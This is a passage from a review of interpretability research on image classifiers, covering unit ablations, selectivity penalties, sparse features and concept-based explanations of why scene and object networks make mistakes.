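The concepts a unit matches also help predict which class the unit matters to most. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the concept scores of units from three copies of the network, trained from different random starts, and tested it on units from two more copies. It correctly predicted the class that suffered most from ablation for 38.7% of the units, which is a good result given up to 365 possible classes and only about 770 units to learn from. Using class selectivity instead of concept scores gave 38.1%.

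Removing the five most important units for a class lowered its accuracy by an average of 28 points, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random units had a negligible effect. The same images seem to have been used both to choose the units and to measure the damage, which would exaggerate these figures somewhat.

To test whether individual units are special, Zhou and colleagues repeated the single ablations after a random rotation like the one in Network Dissection, so that each ablation removed a mixture of units. This did less damage to individual classes, which suggests that information about a class is somewhat concentrated in particular units. It doesn't have to be, though. When they trained a network with half of the last convolutional layer's units randomly switched off at each step, no single unit mattered nearly as much to any class and far fewer units matched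 a concept, yet accuracy was only 2% lower.

### Twenty units for one kind of scene

Bau and colleagues removed groups of units from VGG-16 in a 2020 study. They scored each class on a two-way test, such as ski resort or not, that weights both sides equally, so guessing scores 50%. They used training images to rank the 512 units of the last convolutional layer and validation images to measure the effect of removing them, which avoided choosing and testing units on the same images.

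The four most important units for ski resorts detect snow, mountains, houses and trees. These are the results of removing them and larger groups:

| Units removed | Score on ski resorts | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| none | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | not reported |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

If the network almost never mistakes another scene for a ski resort, these scores mean that it recognised about 63% of ski resorts originally, 28% without the four units, and 7% without the 20.

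The pattern was similar for the other scenes. Removing the 20 most important units for a class reduced its score to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 reduced it by only 3.6 points.

The 20 units also help the network recognize classes other than ski resorts. When Bau and colleagues removed them, overall accuracy fell by 0.7 points, or about 256 points summed over the 365 classes. Ski resorts account for about 56 of these, so the other classes together lost three to four times as much.

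Houses and trees are shared concepts because they appear in many outdoor scenes, yet the house and tree units were among the four that mattered most for recognising ski resorts. This is evidence against a simple rule that recognising shared concepts leads to mistakes, but it isn't conclusive. A "tree unit" might respond mainly to snow-covered firs, which are much more specific to ski resorts than trees in general.

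Bau and colleagues also counted the classes for which each unit was among the four most important. The average was about three, since there were 365 classes and 512 units. Units that were important to many classes matched nameable concepts better than those important to one class or none. This suggests that the concepts people can identify in a network are often shared by several classes.

The matching method may partly explain this result, though. Suppose an object occurs in only one of the 365 scene classes and fills 10% of every photograph in that class. It then covers 0.027% of all pixels, while the method highlights the top 1% of a unit's responses. Unless a unit is silent almost everywhere else, its IoU with the object can't be above 0.027 even if it detects the object perfectly, and a match requires 0.04. Detectors for highly class-specific objects can therefore look uninterpretable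 only because the objects are rare.

### Does removing units correct mistakes?

If recognising a concept misleads the network, removing the units that detect it should correct some of its answers. Zhou and colleagues found that each ablation slightly improved accuracy on a few classes. They don't name these classes because they found no meaningful connection between them and what the unit detects. If the bed unit had been causing the network to label photographs of furniture shops *bedroom*, for example, we would expect accuracy on furniture shops to improve. Chance would also produce small gains in unrelated classes.

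Bau and colleagues report that removing the units least important to a class can raise the network's score on that class. Those units may have been useful for recognising other scenes rather than misleading the network, because the two-way test gives the class's few photographs as much weight as all the others combined. Suppose the network recognises 63 of the 100 ski resorts in the validation set and wrongly labels 0.2% of the 36,400 other photographs as ski resorts, for a score of 81.4%. Removing units that support competing classes might make it answer *ski resort* more often, so that it recognises 73 of the ski resorts but mislabels 5% of the other photographs. Its score would rise to 84%, even though it would mislabel about 1,750 more photographs while recognising only ten more ski resorts.

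A better test is whether removing a unit improves the network's answers over all classes together. Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues (2020), in *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks*, carried out such a test on ImageNet versions of AlexNet and VGG-19. They ablated units in the fully connected layers instead of the convolutional ones. For each unit, they calculated the percentage change in the total loss:

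$$\text{loss ratio} = 100 \times \frac{\text{loss}_{\text{deletion}} - \text{loss}_{\text{original}}}{\text{loss}_{\text{original}}}.$$

Removing a single unit changed the loss very little. In AlexNet's first fully connected layer, removing the median unit raised the loss by 0.053%. Removing one unit that responds to many categories raised it by 0.293%, while removing a highly selective one lowered it by 0.051%, meaning the network did slightly better without it. Over the whole layer, selectivity had a correlation of −0.43 with the loss ratio, so removing more selective units tended to do less harm. The correlation was −0.32 in the same layer of VGG-19, and only about −0.1 in the next layer of both networks.

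In AlexNet's first fully connected layer, 597 of the 4,096 units had above-average selectivity and lowered the total loss when removed. Kanda and colleagues found that removing these units typically raised the loss on the category each responded to most strongly and lowered it on the others. They conclude that selective units help with their own category but can harm performance on the rest.

The improvement on the other categories follows from how the units were chosen. If removing a unit lowers the total loss but raises the loss on one category, the loss on the others must fall. Even these apparently harmful units supported their own category, which is the informative result.

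This is close to the opposite of the 2017 claim, because here the selective units were the ones that could harm other categories. But the experiment provides little evidence about actual mistakes, because Kanda and colleagues used only the five validation images, out of 50, that the network handled best in each category. A lower loss on such images mostly means that the network became slightly more confident in answers that were already right.

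They also removed many units at once and varied the share of less selective units among those that remained. Networks with both selective and less selective units performed better than networks with only one kind. Removing units one at a time would therefore be a poor way to tell which kind a network could do without.

Units for class-specific objects can also be involved in errors, because an object is good evidence for a class only if it is actually present. Bau and colleagues took a photograph that VGG-16 correctly classified as a ski resort and changed its pixels imperceptibly until the network classified it as a bedroom. The snow, mountain, house and tree units responded less, while units for beds, sofas and people's heads responded more strongly in places where the photograph contained no such objects.

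### Training for or against selectivity

In all of these studies, ablation shows what happens when a trained network loses a unit it has come to rely on, but not whether the network needed to learn such a unit. Several units may also do the same job. Leavitt and Morcos mention a 2018 study by Amjad and colleagues that confirmed the earlier results for single units but suggested that selectivity is beneficial when units are ablated cumulatively.

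Leavitt and Morcos therefore changed how networks learn. They added the average selectivity index to the training loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_c y_c \log \hat y_c - \alpha\, \mu_{\text{SI}}.$$

The first term is the usual loss, in which $y_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and $\hat y_c$ is the probability that the network assigns to class $c$. In the second term, $\mu_{\text{SI}}$ is the selectivity index averaged over the units in each convolutional layer and then over the layers. Training penalises selectivity when $\alpha$ is negative and rewards it when $\alpha$ is positive. When $\alpha = 0$, the network is trained on the usual loss alone.

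They trained each network 20 times per setting, from different random starting values. Two networks used CIFAR-10, and a third, ResNet18, used Tiny ImageNet, which has small photographs in 200 classes. These are the results of penalising selectivity:

| Network and images | Average selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | from 0.35 to 0.22 | rose from 51.6% to 53.6% |
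| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | from 0.35 to 0.12 | no significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | reduced about 2.5 times | no change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | reduced about 20 times | fell by about 2 points |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | reduced 5 times | fell by 0.5 points |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | reduced 10 times | fell by about 1 point |

Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy even at the weakest setting tested, and accuracy on Tiny ImageNet eventually fell to about 25%. The damage does not seem to come from units falling silent for nearly all images, which can give them a high selectivity score. Most units still responded to at least 80% of images at a setting where accuracy had already clearly fallen.

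Leavitt and Morcos conclude that class selectivity in individual units is neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance. It is unclear why reducing it helped on Tiny ImageNet but not on CIFAR-10. One possible reason is that their networks had only 450 training images per class on Tiny ImageNet, compared with 4,500 on CIFAR-10. Torralba and colleagues found with their object detectors that sharing features between classes is most useful when examples are scarce. This explanation is only a guess, because the two experiments also differ in the network and the number of classes.

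### Had selectivity only moved?

A network might satisfy the penalty without losing the information its selective units carried. For example, a network with one unit for beds and another for stoves could replace them with a unit that adds the two responses and a unit that subtracts one from the other (plus a constant to keep the result positive). Each new unit would be less selective, but the next layer could combine the two to recover the original bed and stove responses.

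Adding a constant to a unit's responses can also hide its selectivity. A unit that responds with 0.5 to bedrooms and 0 to everything else has a selectivity of 1. Adding 10 to all its responses lowers this to 0.5 / 20.5, or about 0.02, but the next layer can subtract the 10.

One of Leavitt and Morcos's two checks was canonical correlation analysis, which compares two layers by finding the combinations of units in each whose responses to the same images are most strongly correlated. It gives a distance of zero between a layer and a rotated, stretched or shifted copy of itself, so neither of the tricks above affects the result.

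Networks trained from different random starts are never identical, so the distances between networks trained with the same penalty served as a baseline for the distances between those networks and ordinary ones. The distances to ordinary networks were larger at every setting except the weakest one on Tiny ImageNet. If the penalty had only rearranged the responses, the two sets of distances should have been similar, so the penalty had changed what the layers represent. This check alone doesn't show that the combinations of units had become less selective.

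The other check measured that directly. For each layer, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the rotation of its units that gave the highest average selectivity. They found the rotation with one set of images and measured its selectivity on another. The best rotation was always more selective than the actual units, as expected from a search for the maximum. But its selectivity fell as the penalty became stronger, which suggests that the penalty also reduced selectivity in combinations of units.

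In the last two convolutional layers, however, the recoverable selectivity was about the same whatever the penalty. Leavitt and Morcos suggest that this is because these layers are so close to the output, which has to separate the classes. Object detectors are most common in late layers, so the check is least convincing where it would matter most for concepts. A network with low selectivity might still recognise beds in those layers through combinations of units.

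### Sparse features in an aircraft classifier

Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, removed features found by a sparse autoencoder instead of whole units. The experiment used ConvNeXt-Tiny, a modern convolutional network, to sort photographs of aircraft into 70 families, such as *Boeing 747*. The network classified 92.2% of the test images correctly, a far higher accuracy than the scene networks achieve on their tasks.

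Sharma trained an autoencoder with 8,192 features on the network's last feature maps, which divide each photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 cells. He selected eight features that seemed to detect recognisable parts of an aircraft, and tested each on the 50 image patches that activated it most strongly. One test set the feature to zero in every cell and passed the altered values on to the classifier. Another instead blurred the part of the photograph around the patch, an area of up to 3 by 3 cells.

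| Main pattern | Share of patches from one family | Fall in correct logit when suppressed | Predictions changed by blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| fairings under the wing | 36% (A330) | 0.012 | 54% |
| cockpits of old warplanes | 78% (DHC-1) | 0.081 | 38% |
| airliner windows | 78% (Boeing 737) | 0.074 | 12% |
| business jet windows | 90% (Gulfstream) | 0.038 | 16% |
| struts between biplane wings | 98% (DH-82) | 0.121 | 6% |
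| rear landing gear | 100% (Boeing 737) | 0.073 | 4% |
| landing gear struts and nearby fuselage | 100% (Dash 8) | 0.151 | 24% |
| areas near wings and engines | 100% (Boeing 747) | 0.237 | 22% |

Suppressing a feature never changed the predicted class. It lowered the correct logit by an average of 0.098, while suppressing a random feature had almost no effect. Blurring lowered the correct logit by an average of 4.5 and changed 22.0% of predictions. Blurring a random region of the same size changed 4.5% of predictions.

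Sharma's explanation is that the evidence for an aircraft family is spread over several features and regions. Suppressing one feature that responds to the landing gear may leave others that also respond to it. Blurring removes the landing gear from the input along with everything around it, so it can't show how much the landing gear itself contributes.

The table also allows a rough comparison of class-specific and shared features, which Sharma doesn't make. Suppressing the four most class-specific features lowered the correct logit by an average of 0.146, compared with 0.051 for the other four. This fits the idea that class-specific features do more to support the correct answer. Blurring suggests the opposite, since it changed 14% of predictions for the four most specific features and 30% for the others. The families may explain this difference, since an A330 looks much more like other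 airliners than a DH-82 biplane does. Sharma's eight hand-picked features are too few to settle the question.

### From selective units to concepts

The landing gear feature illustrates why a selective detector need not correspond to a class-specific concept. Landing gear is a shared concept, because almost every aircraft has it. But the feature's 50 strongest responses were all to Boeing 737s, so it seems to detect that family's landing gear. A network can turn a shared concept into class-specific evidence by learning how it looks in each class. The 2017 study's uniqueness score would not capture this.

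The selectivity index also puts the boundary between specific and shared units in a different place. Kanda and colleagues called a unit selective if its index was above the median, about 0.90 in AlexNet. With 1,000 categories, a unit that responded equally to 54 of them and to no others would have an index of 0.90. By the same calculation, the index of their example selective unit, 0.96, corresponds to about 21 categories, and that of their example non-selective unit, 0.71, to about 170. A unit that responded equally to all 118 dog breeds and to nothing else would therefore count as non-selective, although it would respond to only about 12% of the categories. Kanda and colleagues suggest calling such units "relatively non-selective".

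A result about selective units may therefore not apply to class-specific concepts. The training experiments are the hardest to relate to concepts. They show that a network can classify well without highly selective units, but Leavitt and Morcos did not examine which objects the altered networks could still detect.

The ablations by Zhou and colleagues and by Bau and colleagues are more useful here because they link individual units to nameable objects and particular scenes. They show that networks depend on detectors for class-specific objects, such as waterfalls, and that one detector can support several classes, as the bed unit does for youth hostels and bedrooms.

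These ablations provide much less evidence about walls, floors and ceilings, the shared concepts that the 2017 study associated with errors, because none of the detailed examples involves a unit for one of these surfaces. A direct test would be to ablate the floor units of a scene network and count how many answers change from wrong to right and from right to wrong. If recognising floors causes the network to misclassify airport terminals, the ablation should correct more answers for terminal photographs than it makes wrong, without causing a larger number of new mistakes in other indoor scenes.

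## Correct and mistaken predictions compared image by image

Ablating a unit and measuring the effect on each class shows which classes depend on it, but not why a network recognised one airport terminal and misclassified the next. To find that out, researchers have to compare individual images. The studies that do so were not designed to compare class-specific concepts with shared ones, so most of what they imply about that difference has to be inferred from their numbers and examples.

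### Errors that depend on a single feature

A ResNet-50 describes each photograph with 2,048 features, and its final layer has a weight for every combination of feature and class. For ImageNet, that makes about two million weights, and nearly every feature has some influence on every answer. In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) kept the trained features and fitted a new final layer in which most weights are zero, so each answer depends on only a few features.

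They used a statistical method called the elastic net. In its simplest form, which predicts a number $y$ from a list of features $x$, it chooses the weights $\beta$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(x_n^\top\beta + \beta_0 - y_n\right)^2 + \lambda\left[\frac{1-\alpha}{2}\lVert\beta\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\lVert\beta\rVert_1\right].$$

The first term measures the prediction error over $N$ training examples. For classification, a classification loss replaces it. The second term penalises large weights, and its $\lVert\beta\rVert_1$ part, the sum of their absolute values, pushes many of them to exactly zero. A very large $\lambda$ makes all the weights zero, and as it is lowered step by step, the model uses more features. Wong and colleagues chose the sparsest layer whose validation accuracy was within 5% of the best. On ImageNet this left 20 to 30 features per class, and accuracy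 fell only from 74.0% to 72.2%.

The few remaining features determine the sparse layer's answers. When each layer used only its ten largest weights for each class, the sparse layer classified 69.8% of the images correctly and the original layer 58.5%.

To explain an error, Wong and colleagues calculated how much each feature favoured the predicted class $p$ over the correct class $l$:

$$\gamma_i = \left(W_{p,i} - W_{l,i}\right) f_i.$$

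Here $f_i$ is the value of feature $i$ for the image, and $W$ contains the weights of the final layer. Setting a single feature to zero corrected over 30% of the sparse layer's errors.

Setting feature $i$ to zero reduces the wrong class's lead by exactly $\gamma_i$. This corrects the error if $\gamma_i$ exceeds that lead and no third class moves ahead. Errors with a narrow lead are therefore the easiest to correct, so the 30% may include many near-ties.

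Wong and colleagues then tested whether people could see the pattern that had triggered the responsible feature. They used a version of the network trained to resist tiny adversarial changes to its input, because people find its features easier to interpret. Its sparse layer was about 57.7% accurate and used an average of 39 features per class. In 26% of its errors (5,673 images), a single feature was responsible.

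Five crowd workers judged each image in a random sample of 1,330 of these images, without seeing the correct or the predicted label. Beside each photograph, they saw two artificial pictures, each generated to activate one feature as strongly as possible. One picture showed the feature that most favoured the correct class. The other showed either the feature responsible for the error or, as a control, a random one. The workers selected the pictures that matched the photograph, and if they selected both, they chose the better match.

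| Feature shown beside the correct class's feature | Matches the photograph | Better match than the correct class's feature |
|---|---|---|
| Feature responsible for the error | 70.7% | 60.1% |
| Random feature | 16.6% | 10.6% |

In most of these errors, the network responded to a pattern that people also saw in the photograph, and in 60% of them people thought this pattern matched the photograph better than the pattern for the correct class. The control makes it unlikely that the workers accepted whatever picture they saw.

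The labels may be part of the reason, since many ImageNet photographs show objects of several classes. If a photograph labelled *desk* has a large computer mouse in the foreground, the "wrong" feature should match the photograph better. The study also covers only errors that one feature can explain, which leaves out about three quarters of this network's mistakes.

### Whether the responsible features are shared

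If the 2017 claim by Xie and colleagues applies to individual errors, the features that cause them should often be ones that the correct class also has. Wong and colleagues don't test this, and their correction rate can't show whether it is true.

Suppose a network labels a suspension bridge *pier*, which scores 0.4 higher than the correct class. A water feature has a weight of 0.5 for both classes, so its $\gamma$ is zero and it can't contribute to the error, however much water is in the photograph. A railing feature with a value of 3 has a weight of 0.5 for *pier* and 0.3 for *suspension bridge*, so its $\gamma$ is 0.6. A wooden-plank feature, also with a value of 3, has a weight of 0.2 for *pier* and zero for *suspension bridge*, so its $\gamma$ is also 0.6. Setting either the shared railing feature or the *pier*-specific plank feature to zero corrects the error.

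Classes often share features in the sparse layer. It uses 39 features for each of 1,000 classes and has 2,048 features in total, so the average feature has a weight for about 19 classes. But some of those weights may be negative, and 19 is only about 2% of ImageNet's classes.

An appendix to the paper examines sharing for pairs of classes instead of individual errors. The more features two classes had in common in the sparse layer, the more often the network confused them. For example, it mistook one of pier and suspension bridge for the other in 16% of cases and made the reverse mistake in 24%, and at least five features supported both classes. This pattern fits the 2017 claim, but it also fits the alternative suggested by Torralba and colleagues, that classes with many features in common are confusable because little else distinguishes them.

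Huang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) give a similar example in *ConceptExplainer*. Their software, which lets people browse the concepts a network has learned, found "white fur" in both white wolves and Samoyeds, a breed of white dog. They suggest that such overlaps can reveal why a network confuses two classes. This is plausible, but the example shows only that the two classes share the concept. To show that white fur causes the confusion, they would have to find that it makes the network more likely to predict *white wolf* for the Samoyed photographs it gets wrong.

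### Confusion within groups of similar classes

In *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?*, Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues (2017) counted how often publicly available networks confused each ImageNet class with each other class, and arranged the counts in a grid with similar classes next to each other. More than 98% of the errors fell into two blocks, one for natural things such as plants and animals and one for artefacts such as vehicles and devices. If the errors had been random, two blocks of similar size would have contained only about half of them. Within each block, most of the confusions fell into smaller blocks.

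Linear classifiers trained separately on each layer's responses showed where in the network this grouping arises. Early layers separated the broad groups almost as well as the final output did, but separating the members of a narrow group, such as different kinds of dog, took deeper layers. Broad distinctions also came first during training. After one pass through the training images, AlexNet already distinguished natural objects from artefacts, and most of the later improvement was within groups.

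For individual units, Alsallakh and colleagues measured how well a unit $u$ separates a group $G$ from everything else:

$$R_G(u) = \frac{Q_{1/4}\left(\text{responses to images in } G\right)}{Q_{3/4}\left(\text{responses to all other images}\right)}.$$

The ratio divides the response that three quarters of the group's images exceed by the response that three quarters of the other images fall below. In an early layer of GoogLeNet, a convolutional network from 2014, no unit responded selectively to wheeled vehicles, but in a later layer some did. Group features were mostly shapes, poses and backgrounds. Classes that belong to no common group shared some colours and textures, and some units that detect the pose of vehicles also responded strongly to mammals.

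These findings suggest one reason why recognising a shared concept could accompany errors without causing them. A feature for dogs in general narrows the answer from ImageNet's 1,000 classes to its 118 dog breeds but doesn't help to choose among them. Breeds are easy to confuse, so the network can recognise a dog and still pick the wrong breed. A comparison across classes could therefore find that strong recognition of dogs goes with low accuracy, even though the network would do much worse without the dog feature. The same could be true of floors and airport terminals, since a floor helps to rule out streets and beaches but not corridors.

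Another experiment supports the view that group features are useful. Alsallakh and colleagues trained AlexNet with added branches that sorted images into groups, starting with three groups at the first layer, then removed the branches after training. The error rate fell from 42.6% to 34.3%. Part of this improvement may come from the extra training signal that the branches send to the early layers, regardless of how the images are grouped. A comparison with arbitrary groups would help separate the two effects.

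The analysis of strawberries shows how a missing shared concept can cause mistakes. In one layer of GoogLeNet, the most relevant unit for strawberries detects red objects, and the next three detect dots, bumps and roughly triangular natural shapes. None of these properties is unique to strawberries, and red is especially widely shared, but together they identify the class. The network often misclassifies unripe strawberries and black-and-white photographs of ripe ones, which don't activate the red unit.

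Some confusions come from the class definitions, not the network. Alsallakh and colleagues found problems with the definitions of about 5% of the classes. For example, *sunglass* and *sunglasses* mean the same thing, and a *monitor* is part of a *desktop computer*. Such pairs inevitably share nearly all their concepts, which inflates any relationship between shared concepts and errors.

### The objects detected in misclassified scenes

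In *Knowledge-Aware Neuron Interpretation for Scene Classification*, Guan, Lécué and colleagues (2024) asked whether the objects a network detects in a misclassified photograph fit the scene it predicted better than the correct one. Among studies of scenes, this is the closest image-by-image counterpart to the 2017 study.

One photograph shows a bedroom that the network labelled *utility room*, apparently because its units matched an armchair, the floor, a wall and other things, but not the bed, which is a class-specific object. The network also misclassified a photograph of a living room, apparently because it responded mainly to books and a bookcase, which are more typical of a library.

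To test this more widely, they needed a list of the objects that belong to each scene. They took it from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge that links terms such as "bed" and "bedroom". They call the listed objects core concepts, and there are two versions:

- *Scoping* core concepts are all the objects that ConceptNet links to a scene and that also appear in the dataset's photographs of it.
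- *Identifier* core concepts form a shorter list. The candidates are the scoping concepts plus the scene's two most common objects. Guan and colleagues keep those that appear in at least a certain percentage of the scene's photographs, and set the percentage as high as they can without giving any two scenes the same list.

Several classes can share a core concept in this sense. The core concepts for a bedroom, for example, are bed, cabinet, armchair, floor, wall, nightstand and lamp, and floors and walls are typical shared concepts. Even identifier lists can share a concept such as "wall", because they only have to differ as whole lists.

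Guan and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 on ADE20K. They compared the regions that the network's units highlighted in each photograph with the outlines of the objects in it, and counted an object as detected if at least one unit's region overlapped its outline enough. A photograph's consistency score for a scene is the share of that scene's core concepts that the network detected in the photograph.

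| With the main overlap threshold | Scoping concepts | Identifier concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassified photographs that fit the predicted scene better than the true one | 78.0% | 50.3% |
| Average consistency with the true scene, correctly classified photographs | 11.8% | 49.6% |
| Average consistency with the true scene, misclassified photographs | 9.2% | 44.1% |

The last two rows show that the network detected somewhat more of the objects that belong to a scene in photographs it classified correctly than in those it misclassified. The difference of 5.5 percentage points for identifier concepts fits the idea that recognising a scene's characteristic objects helps the network classify the scene correctly. But the difference is small, and it may come partly from the photographs, since the network can detect a bed only if there is one in the picture.

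The consistency score tends to be higher for scenes with fewer core concepts. If a network detects three objects that are on both scenes' lists, the consistency is 0.3 for a scene with ten core concepts and 0.1 for one with thirty. The 78% in the first row is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that misclassified scenes contain objects from the scene the network wrongly predicted.

Another measure in the same paper suggests that this may have happened often. This difference score is the number of detected objects that are *not* on a scene's list, divided by the length of the list. By the paper's formula, it was also higher for the predicted scene in 87.4% of misclassified photographs. The two scores for a scene add up to the number of detected objects divided by the length of its list, so both can be higher for the predicted scene only if its list is shorter. The predicted scene must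 therefore have the shorter list in at least 65% of the misclassified photographs (78.0 + 87.4 − 100). However, the wording around the formula implies the opposite comparison, and if the wording is right, this argument doesn't apply.

With the identifier lists, which come closer to class-specific objects, the wrong scene had the higher consistency score in only about half of the mistakes. The proportion was similar (53% to 60%) in ResNet-50, DenseNet-161 and AlexNet. Ties don't count as a higher score, and short lists produce many ties. So the typical objects of a wrong scene, like the books in the living room, don't seem to explain most of the errors.

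Guan and colleagues also looked for harmful units. For each scene, they ranked units by how much more often they matched non-core concepts than core ones. They then switched off the 20 highest-ranked units and retested the network on photographs it had misclassified. Accuracy rose by about 1.3%. This is weak evidence that the units were harmful, because the network had misclassified all of these photographs, so its accuracy on them could not fall.

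A larger improvement in the paper, from 53.0% to 67.1%, comes from training a second classifier on the network's features and the consistency scores. As the paper defines them, those scores require the outlines of the objects in the photograph, so the second classifier had information from human annotators that the original network lacked.

### Accuracy when a unit responds

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, studied the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes. For each unit, they measured the network's accuracy on the inputs that activate it. If a unit detects something misleading, this accuracy should be low.

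"Compositional Explanations of Neurons" describes each unit with a logical formula instead of a single concept. Network Dissection labeled one unit "bullring", but the unit responds to sports fields in general. A better formula includes pitches, volleyball courts, baseball fields and others, but excludes football fields. A search builds these formulas step by step and keeps the ones with the highest IoU. Formulas with up to ten concepts raised the average IoU from 0.059 to 0.099.

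The better a unit matched its formula, the more accurate the network was when the unit responded, with a correlation of 0.31. With 512 units, that correlation is unlikely to be chance, but it accounts for only about 10% of the variation in accuracy between them. Mu and Andreas found the reverse in a network that judges whether one sentence follows from another. There the correlation was −0.60, because the units that were easiest to describe responded to superficial clues, such as the word "nobody". A close match with a concept therefore doesn't guarantee that the concept is good evidence for the correct answer.

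The correlation of 0.31 is hard to interpret for two reasons. First, units respond in different scenes, and some scenes are easier to classify than others. A unit for baseball fields will look accurate if baseball fields are easy to classify, whether or not the unit helps. Second, the method highlights only the top 0.5% of a unit's responses. As in Network Dissection, even a perfect detector for a large shared surface, such as a wall, would therefore count as poorly matched unless its formula narrows the description. If such detectors respond mainly in indoor scenes that are hard to tell apart, this alone would help produce the correlation.

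Mu and Andreas also used their formulas to change predictions on purpose. One of the units that contributes most to *clean room*, a kind of laboratory, also detects ice and igloos. When they pasted an igloo into a photograph of a corridor, the network's prediction changed from *corridor* to *clean room*. Three other networks did not make this mistake, so it reflects how one unit in this network mixes concepts. One of the units that contributes most to *swimming hole* responds to water that isn't blue. When they turned the water blue in a photograph of a swimming hole, many networks changed their prediction to *grotto*, which suggests a bias in the training photographs.

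An igloo is highly class-specific, yet here it pushed the network towards an unrelated class. Objects that commonly surround a class's namesake can also mislead networks. When Wong and colleagues added chain-link fences to ImageNet photographs, the network predicted *ballplayer*, and when they added water, it predicted *snorkel*. Mu and Andreas warn against treating their explanations as causal proof, since a formula describes when a unit responds and may leave out concepts that the annotators didn't label.

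### Correcting an answer by changing its concepts

*Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations* (Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2021) presents a method that takes a misclassified image and searches for the concepts that would have to change for the network to classify it correctly. In the paper's opening example, a network mistakes a zebra for an African hunting dog. According to the method, adding stripes or removing polka dots would make the network more likely to predict *zebra*.

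The method starts with a bank of concepts, such as snow, stripes or blurriness. For each of 170 concepts, the researchers collected 100 images that contain it and 100 that don't. They ran these images through a ResNet-18 and trained a linear classifier to separate the two sets using the values in the layer before the output. The classifier gives a direction in which those values change when the concept is present. The researchers discarded two concepts that the classifier couldn't learn reliably.

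For a misclassified image, they then look for the smallest combination of concepts that corrects the answer:

$$\min_{w}\; \mathcal{L}\big(y,\; t(b(x) + w\tilde C)\big) + \alpha\lVert w\rVert_1 + \beta\lVert w\rVert_2.$$

Here $b(x)$ is the list of values for image $x$, $t$ is the final layer, and the rows of $\tilde C$ are the concept directions. The vector $w$ specifies how much of each concept to add or remove. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is low when the network gives the correct class $y$ a high probability, and the other terms keep the number and size of the changes small. The method cannot add a concept that is already in the image or remove one that is absent.

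To check the explanations, Abid and colleagues trained 20 networks with a known flaw. Each learned to recognise five kinds of animal, but one kind always appeared with the same concept in its training photographs. For instance, every dog was in snow. They then gave each network photographs of that animal without the concept. The planted concept was among the method's top three explanations for 95% of the mistakes, compared with 4% for networks trained without the flaw.

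This is much better validation than most explanations of errors receive, because the cause was known in advance. But the planted errors are all of one type. Snow was in every training photograph of a dog, and the network failed when the snow was missing. The experiment shows that the method can find a concept whose *absence* causes a mistake, but it doesn't test the case that matters most for walls and floors, where the presence of a concept supports the wrong class. The chest X-ray experiment in the same paper comes closer to testing that case. A network trained only on frontal images misclassified 150 images taken from the side, and for all of them the method identified the side view as the main thing to remove.

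The result also depends on the concept bank, because the method can attribute a mistake only to concepts in the bank. When the planted concept was missing, the method returned similar concepts or ones that often occur with it.

Later studies apply related ideas to single examples. *Looking in the mirror* (2025), for instance, gradually changes an image until the network recognises its true class. The network classified one coat as a shirt until the method smoothed away its checked pattern. Coats and shirts can both be checked, so checks seem to be a shared concept that the network associated more strongly with shirts.

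*Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) changes a scene-classification network's internal values for a photograph that the network had correctly labelled *driveway*. In two trials, removing one concept left the label unchanged, but then adding another changed it to *apartment building* in one trial and *runway* in the other.

*From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026) traces chains of concepts through a network's layers. Its main example of an error is a photograph of a tiger cat that the network classified as a boxer dog. The lower half of the photograph supported both *tiger cat* and *tiger* through a shared concept, and the two chains differed only in how strongly they involved "striped feline". The paper attributes the error to the network's failure to resolve these competing influences. But support for *tiger* doesn't lower the logit of *tiger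 cat*, so the shared concept can't by itself explain why the network predicted a dog.

### One error, several explanations

All these methods explain an error by finding a change that would have prevented it, and usually several changes would have. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) notes that any image that changes the classification is in principle a counterfactual explanation, and that its quality depends on how close it is to the original. Choosing by closeness can still leave more than one explanation.

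In the probability example, a kitchen contains a microwave, a table, a chair and a plate. A classifier that wrongly treats the table, chair and plate as independent gives *dining room* a probability of 59%. Removing any one of the three raises the probability of *kitchen* to 55% and corrects the answer. Adding a stove also corrects it. The classifier's actual fault is that it counted the same evidence three times. Any explanation based on one of these four changes misses this, because it attributes the error to a shared object or to the missing stove, a class-specific object.

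Wong and colleagues removed each feature responsible for an error only from the image that the network had misclassified, so their 30% figure doesn't measure how many correct predictions depended on the same features.

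## Objects and scene labels: experiments that remove or add objects in images

Removing the people from a photograph of a tennis match may stop a network from detecting the racket, even though the racket is still fully visible. Because researchers edit the photograph instead of the network, they can measure an object's effect on the network's answer without knowing which units detect that object. But editing works worst on walls and floors, the shared concepts that the 2017 study associated with errors.

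### Comparing a photograph with its edited copy

Photographs with and without an object usually differ in other ways too. Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, tested a classifier on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with outlines around 80 kinds of object. They measured mean average precision (mAP), which is high when the classifier ranks photographs that contain an object above those that don't. The classifier's mAP was 0.62 on photographs with a single object and 0.57 on photographs with several. An object photographed alone is probably larger and clearer, so this gap doesn't show that the presence of other objects makes an object harder to recognise. Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, mention that skateboards without a person appear from more varied viewpoints than skateboards with one, which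 could instead make the skateboards without a person harder to recognise.

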